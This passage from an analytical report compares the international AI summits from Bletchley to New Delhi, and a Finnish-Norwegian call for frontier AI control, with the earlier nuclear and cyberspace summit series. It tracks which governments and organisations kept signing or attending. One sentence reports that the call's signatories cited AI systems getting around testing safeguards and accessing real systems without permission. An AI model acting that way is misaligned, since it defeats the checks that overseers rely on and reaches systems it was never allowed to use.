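The forum probably lasted because it has members, a permanent organisation and a task that most governments want done. Countries that disagree about internet freedom can still train people to respond to cyberattacks. The network of AI safety institutes has some of the same advantages. But the GFCE's survival does not mean that governments reached the agreement on norms Hague wanted.

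### How distance affects who comes

The nuclear summits show that delegation rank also depends on geography. They are unusually useful for checking this because nearly the same countries took part each time. The table gives the number of countries in two regions that sent a head of state or government.

| Region | Washington, 2010 | Seoul, 2012 | The Hague, 2014 | Washington, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
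| Latin America (4 countries) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| South-East Asia (6 countries) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Many Latin American leaders went to Washington, but none went to The Hague in 2014. South-East Asian leaders were most likely to attend in Seoul. The leaders of Belgium, Britain and Germany all went to The Hague, though none had gone to Seoul. This pattern suggests that the rank of a country's representative did not mainly reflect its concern about nuclear terrorism, since Latin American concern is unlikely to have disappeared in 2014 and returned two years later.

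Factors other than distance may also explain attendance. An invitation from an American president is hard to refuse, and elections or crises at home keep some leaders away. With so few countries, one or two scheduling conflicts could change the pattern. Timing can also affect the size of a delegation. India sent a smaller one than planned to the Seoul cyberspace conference because of a sudden cabinet reshuffle.

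Even at a single meeting, the rank of a country's representative did not reliably indicate its commitment. President Xi Jinping attended the summit in The Hague, but China did not join the 35 countries that promised to follow the IAEA's recommendations. Mexico did join, although it sent only a deputy minister.

Money also affects attendance, because a poorer government may care a great deal about a subject but be unable to pay for a large team. The Dutch preparatory events were partly meant to raise low participation from developing countries. When attendance rises after a host spends more on including these countries, the increase may reflect the host's budget more than any change in their interest.

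### Familiar host cities

The AI summits and the cyberspace conferences have followed a similar route. Both began in Britain, later met in Seoul and a Western European city, and drew their largest attendance yet in New Delhi. The nuclear summits also met in Seoul and The Hague, as did the summits on military AI. The cyberspace conferences stopped after New Delhi, but the similar route is not enough reason to expect the AI summits to stop there too.

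The sequence is not evidence for that, because few governments have the money, diplomats and ambition to host such a meeting, and the same names would recur by chance. The match also leaves out Budapest, which hosted the cyberspace series between London and Seoul. The cyberspace conference in New Delhi ended without an agreed declaration in 2017, while the 2026 AI summit there produced one that gained 92 signatories. The AI series also already has a host for 2027, which the cyberspace conferences lacked at the same point.

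A better reason for concern is that in both series nobody had a duty to keep the meetings going.

### Four points of comparison with the AI summits

| | Nuclear Security Summits | Cyberspace conferences | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Almost fixed after 2012 | Grew at each new host | Changes with each host |
| Topic | Widened slightly | Widened into general internet policy | Moved from frontier AI to wider access and investment |
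| Tracking of pledges | Governments reported at the next summit | No comparable reporting | No mechanism in the New Delhi Declaration |
| Loss of a major power | Russia left before the last summit | China and Russia never shared the original aim | The United States refused one text and signed the next |

Stable membership made it easier to keep track of pledges. A government making a pledge in 2010 knew the same 46 others would probably be there in 2012. The nuclear summits kept their membership stable by leaving out almost three-quarters of the UN's members, and Russia and Baklitsky both objected to that kind of selection.

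Widening the topic did not necessarily weaken a summit series. In 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, South Korea added the security of radioactive sources and the link between security and safety to the nuclear summits. Some governments feared this would dilute the agenda, but participants continued the original work of making and reporting pledges about uranium and plutonium. The cyberspace conferences had no equivalent core task, and at the AI summits the original subject had disappeared from the main text by 2026.

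The AI summits could most easily move closer to the nuclear summits by tracking what governments pledge. Each government could announce one specific action in Geneva in 2027 and report on it at the following summit, even if governments don't agree on a stronger declaration. Outside groups could check the reports, as the Arms Control Association did for the nuclear pledges.

Pledges on AI would be harder to track than pledges on nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and confirm that it has left a country. If a government promises to test frontier models, others can dispute which models count and how good the tests were. Most governments also have no frontier developers under their jurisdiction, so they would have less to pledge than the countries that gave up nuclear material. The United States and China would have the most to report, but the nuclear summits had no way to keep a major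 power reporting once it decided to leave.

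## How the same governments behaved from one meeting to the next

The number of countries signing a summit text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi. We can see how many of the original 28 kept signing by checking the official lists for four later texts.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the ministers' countries in its opening paragraph. The best list for Paris, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has 58 countries, and the best for New Delhi, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, has 90. The last text, the Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026, did not come from a summit. Its signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international body that could set standards and verify compliance.

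Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 25 signed the Seoul ministerial statement, a retention rate of 89 per cent. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign. Mexico and New Zealand did, but they don't count towards retention because they were not among the original 28. Their signatures brought the total to 27, only one fewer than at Bletchley.

The table groups the 28 countries by which later texts they signed.

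| Bletchley countries | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile, France, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Rwanda, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | No | Yes | No |
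| Brazil, China | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ireland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Turkey | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Signed, out of 28** | 25 | 22 | 26 | 10 |
| **Retention from Bletchley** | 89% | 79% | 93% | 36% |

The figures for the call are from its launch on 21 September, as recorded in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories represented 20 countries, because two were Finland's president and prime minister and one was Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. With only 20 countries, retention from Bletchley could not have been higher than 71 per cent.

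Retention can also run from each text to the next, which brings in countries that joined after Bletchley.

| Earlier text | Later text | Countries that signed the earlier text | Countries that signed both | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Seoul | 28 | 25 | 89% |
| Seoul | Paris | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Paris | New Delhi | 58 | 51 | 88% |
| New Delhi | Finnish-Norwegian call | 90 | 16 | 18% |

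The number of signatories grew by 32 between Paris and New Delhi, but seven that had signed in Paris did not sign in New Delhi: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. South Africa later signed the call, as did Bahrain, Moldova and Turkey, which also had not signed in New Delhi.

### How far the percentages could move

The result for Paris is the least certain, because three countries appear to have signed after 11 February 2025 and no list names them. Britain and the United States stayed out, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey could be among the late signatories. If three of those four signed, retention in Paris would be 89 per cent, the same as in Seoul. If all four signed, it would be 93 per cent, but that is possible only if HCAMag's total of 64 signatories is right.

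Other uncertainties have smaller effects. Counting New Zealand as a Bletchley country, because it joined the Declaration in October 2024, changes each figure by about one percentage point at most. The call was still open for other leaders to endorse, and the day after the launch Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. If the extra one was a Bletchley country, retention would be 39 per cent. Newspaper totals cannot replace the lists. The headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gives 81, while the first sentence gives 88 countries and organisations.

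Six of the 28 countries belong to the European Union, and their signatures in Paris followed a joint decision. Without them, retention falls from 79 to 73 per cent in Paris and from 36 to 27 per cent for the call. The six split on the call. Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain signed it, as did von der Leyen, but France and Italy did not.

Retention also gives every country the same weight, which is a larger problem. The UN scientific panel estimates that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. These estimates allow a rough correction, although they describe 2026. The table shows the share of this computing power in countries that signed each text.

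| Text | Retention by country | Share of this computing power in the Bletchley countries that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 89% | Between 75% and 85% |
| Paris | 79% | Between 15% and 25% |
| New Delhi | 93% | At least 90% |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 36% | At most 10% |

Seoul and Paris were similar in number of countries but very different in computing power, because China was missing from Seoul and the United States from Paris. Computing power is an imperfect measure of a country's importance, since a country can use AI dangerously without owning many chips, but it is a reasonable guide to where companies can build the most advanced systems.

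### The countries that kept signing

Eighteen of the 28 countries signed all four summit texts, and eight of those also signed the call. The eight come from five continents: Kenya, Canada, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and three European countries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

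The ten countries that had agreed the statement on safety testing at Bletchley were only slightly more likely to sign the call than the other 18. Four of the ten signed (Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore), or 40 per cent, compared with six of the other 18, or 33 per cent. One more signature among the 18 would have nearly closed the gap.

Of the 15 countries that Velasco and colleagues proposed for a permanent core, seven signed the call and eight did not. Only three of the other 13 Bletchley countries signed.

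The ten countries that signed every summit text but not the call do not necessarily oppose it. France held its own meeting seven weeks later, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions the Finnish-Norwegian call among the efforts that prepared the way. Britain signed neither the call nor the Paris summit text. Stanciuc reported that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Both governments may have preferred to lead their own initiatives.

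### The countries that left and came back

Eight countries did not sign one summit's text but signed the next. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign in Seoul but did in Paris. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris but did in New Delhi.

We can compare these countries with the ones that had signed the previous text. The comparison covers only the 28 Bletchley countries, from Seoul to Paris and from Paris to New Delhi.

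| What the country did with one text | Cases | Signed the next text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed it | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| Did not sign it | 9 | 8 | 89% |

Countries that had not signed one text were about as likely to sign the next as countries that had. The small difference favored the non-signers, but nine cases are too few for it to mean anything, and the late signatures in Paris could change it. Still, if signing one text put strong pressure on governments to sign the next, we would expect earlier signers to be clearly more likely to sign. Governments seem to have decided on each text separately.

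That makes the American and British refusals to sign in Paris less serious than they looked at the time, and it also makes a signature less reassuring.

### Turkey and Nigeria

Turkey missed both the Paris and New Delhi summits, so by early 2026 it looked like the one clear case of a country dropping out. Its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, later signed the call, which goes further on controlling frontier AI than any of the summit texts.

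Nigeria is the only Bletchley country that signed neither text in 2026. It had signed in Seoul and Paris, and in Paris it also helped found the platform for public interest AI. The New Delhi Declaration deals mostly with access and development, so Nigeria's absence from the list is surprising. There appears to be no public explanation, and an official may just not have approved the text in time.

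None of the 28 governments has clearly left for good. At least 27 have signed a text on AI with other governments since the start of 2026, though for most of them the New Delhi Declaration is the only such text this report covers.

### A new government, a different host or a different text

Ten of the 28 countries missed at least one summit text. The table shows how well each possible cause fits.

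| Country | Missed | New leader since the last text it signed | Role of the host | Role of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Paris | Yes | No sign of one | Probably important |
| United Kingdom | Paris | Yes | No sign of one | The stated reason |
| China | Seoul | No | Left out of the leaders' session | Possible |
| Brazil | Seoul | No | No sign of one | No sign of one |
| Ireland | Seoul | Yes | No sign of one | Unlikely, since the EU signed |
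| Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia | Paris | No | Unknown | Possible |
| Turkey | Paris and New Delhi | No | Unknown | Unlikely, since it signed the call |
| Nigeria | New Delhi | No | Unknown | Unlikely, since it signed in Seoul |

A change of government best explains why the United States refused to sign in Paris, three weeks after Donald Trump took office. It can't explain why the same administration signed in New Delhi. The change in the text explains that decision much better, because the passages the administration disliked were gone.

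In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives between the Seoul and Paris meetings, so a change of government could also explain why Britain didn't sign in Paris. But Britain signed in New Delhi under Labour, although that text had even less of what Britain had found missing in Paris. Neither the change of government nor the text explains both decisions.

In other countries, new leaders made little difference. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands changed leaders after Bletchley, and the new leaders, Mark Carney, Friedrich Merz and Rob Jetten, signed the call. Seven of the ten countries with a gap had the same leader throughout, including China, Israel and Turkey. A new government is therefore not necessary for a change in behaviour, and is usually not enough to cause one.

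China signed texts at the summits hosted by Britain, France and India, but not at the one hosted by South Korea. Its exclusion from the leaders' session in Seoul explains this better than the host's identity does. South Korea is an American ally, but so are Britain and France, and India is China's regional rival.

Hosts and sponsors also affect who signs by actively seeking signatures, as India did in New Delhi. Six of the 20 countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call are Nordic or Baltic, which is every country in that region except Lithuania and Sweden. Finland and Norway probably asked their neighbours first, so the list may reflect their contacts as much as worldwide opinion.

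Some governments may also have disliked particular phrases in the Paris text. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, signatories call for a global reflection that includes humanitarian law and gender equality. Neither subject is in the Seoul ministers' statement or the New Delhi Declaration, and Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and the United States signed both documents. The phrase "human rights" is a less likely obstacle because the Seoul statement also includes it. This explanation is a guess based on the wording, and no government has confirmed it.

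### Which organisations came back

The UK government published participant lists for both Bletchley and Seoul, so the same calculation works for attendance. Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries on the Bletchley list but share one on the Seoul list, so they count as one participant in the table.

| Group | On the Bletchley list | Also on the Seoul list | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 20 | 71% |
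| Multilateral bodies | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Companies and industry bodies | 39 | 14 | 36% |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 7 | 15% |

Governments kept signing more reliably than they kept attending, with retention of 89 per cent for signatures and 71 per cent for attendance.

The fourteen companies and industry bodies on both lists are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, the Frontier Model Forum, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Tencent and xAI. They include most of the leading developers. Those that dropped off were mainly chip designers (such as Arm and Graphcore), smaller AI companies (such as Adept and Conjecture), and defence or security firms (such as Helsing and Darktrace). The most important exception is Alibaba, which also dropped off but builds large general-purpose models.

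Only seven academic and civil society bodies are on both lists: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute, Mila (a research institute in Quebec) and the Technology Innovation Institute, which the Seoul organisers listed with the companies. The number is low mostly because the Seoul guest list was shorter.

No comparable participant list appears to be public for Paris. The closest substitute is the first list of signatories from the Élysée, which ends with 15 organisations. Ten of them had been on the Bletchley list. Six of those ten are international bodies, including the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which is listed under its French initials, PMIA. The other four are the Center for Democracy and Technology, Hugging Face, Partnership on AI and, apparently, the Institute for Advanced Study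 in Princeton.

None of those four was on the Seoul list. The groups that returned in Paris therefore differed from those that had returned in Seoul, which suggests that each host's choices mattered more than a stable core of participants. French officials left all four off the corrected list, so it is unclear whether the four formally endorsed the text.

The records for 2026 are only partial. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, which were on both earlier lists, sent top executives to New Delhi, according to The Pioneer. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call in November. All four had signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore have the most continuous public record of taking part of any company.

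Among campaign and research groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute have the longest attendance record. Both were on the Bletchley and Seoul lists, and both had speakers on the final panel of the UN dialogue in Geneva. They have kept attending even though both have criticised the summits.

### Did governments lose interest in safety?

Twenty-five of the 28 Bletchley countries signed the Seoul statement, which was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. In it, ministers recognised a role for themselves in setting up "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models and planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate". This does not fit a steady decline in interest in safety, which should have made these countries less willing to sign texts about frontier risks.

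The next two summits are not a proper test of the idea, because a government that still cared about frontier risks had no stronger summit text to sign.

The language that hosts put forward clearly weakened. In a passage quoted in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the signatories called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent". In the matching sentence from New Delhi, the signatories called a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" only "important".

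The call was the next chance for governments to support stronger language, and ten Bletchley countries signed it on the first day, including Turkey, which had signed neither of the two weaker texts. New events may have revived some governments' interest, since the signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and accessed real systems without permission.

Falling interest is a better explanation for some of the other 18 countries. South Korea and Britain organised the two summits that dealt most with safety, and neither had signed the call when it was launched. But Britain wanted an agreement of its own, and a missing signature on one day in September doesn't show whether a government had lost interest or was still deciding.

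### Did the United States and China divide the group?

The United States and China made the same choice on three of the five texts. Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither signed the call. They split over the texts from Seoul and Paris. They agreed more often than one would expect if their rivalry put them on opposite sides and left other countries to choose between them.

Britain, Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia signed exactly the same texts as the United States, and all four have close security ties with it. Brazil has the same record as China, and both belong to the BRICS group of emerging economies.

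The other governments' signatures do not fit a division into two camps. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea are also close American allies, and all five signed in Paris without the United States. Australia, Canada and Germany then signed a call for mandatory testing that the United States did not sign. Kazakhstan, a founding member of the Chinese-led AI organisation, also signed that call.

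Without the United States and China, retention among the other 26 Bletchley countries is 92 per cent in Seoul, 81 per cent in Paris, 92 per cent in New Delhi and 38 per cent for the call. These figures are almost the same as for all 28. The two powers' signatures matter far more than most, and rivalry may explain what they did, but it does not explain why the whole group's retention rose and fell.

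### Were the texts written to be easy to sign?

If countries sign because a text is undemanding, we would expect fewer of the original countries to sign more demanding texts. The New Delhi Declaration is the least demanding on controlling frontier AI, followed by the Paris statement, the Seoul statement and the call.

| Text, from least to most demanding | Retention from Bletchley |
|---|---|
| New Delhi | 93% |
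| Paris | 79% |
| Seoul | 89% |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 36% |

The four texts form six pairs, and in five of them the less demanding text kept more countries. The exception is Paris and Seoul. This explanation fits better than the other two, but four texts are very few. Even if retention had nothing to do with how demanding a text was, a match at least this good would happen by chance one time in six.

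The figure for the call may also be low for other reasons. It dates from the launch, while the New Delhi figure includes late signatures. The call was a personal appeal from leaders and was not tied to a meeting their governments were expected to attend.

The call also isn't demanding in the sense that Downs and colleagues gave to depth. Its signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing and ask UN members to "explore" a new institution, but they don't promise to pass a law themselves. Governments with frontier developers at home were about as likely to sign as the others, though they should have been much less likely to if the prospect of regulating their own companies had put them off. Six of the 28 countries were home to companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, and two of the six (33 per cent), Canada and the United Arab Emirates, signed the call, compared with 36 per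 cent of the other 22. The countries with most of the industry did not sign, however.

The Paris summit is the hardest case for this explanation. The commitments in its text were weaker than those in the Seoul statement on frontier AI, but six countries that signed in Seoul are missing from the Paris list, including two that had led the work on testing. Some may have declined because of what signing would have signalled, and others may have signed late, since the late signatories aren't named on any list.
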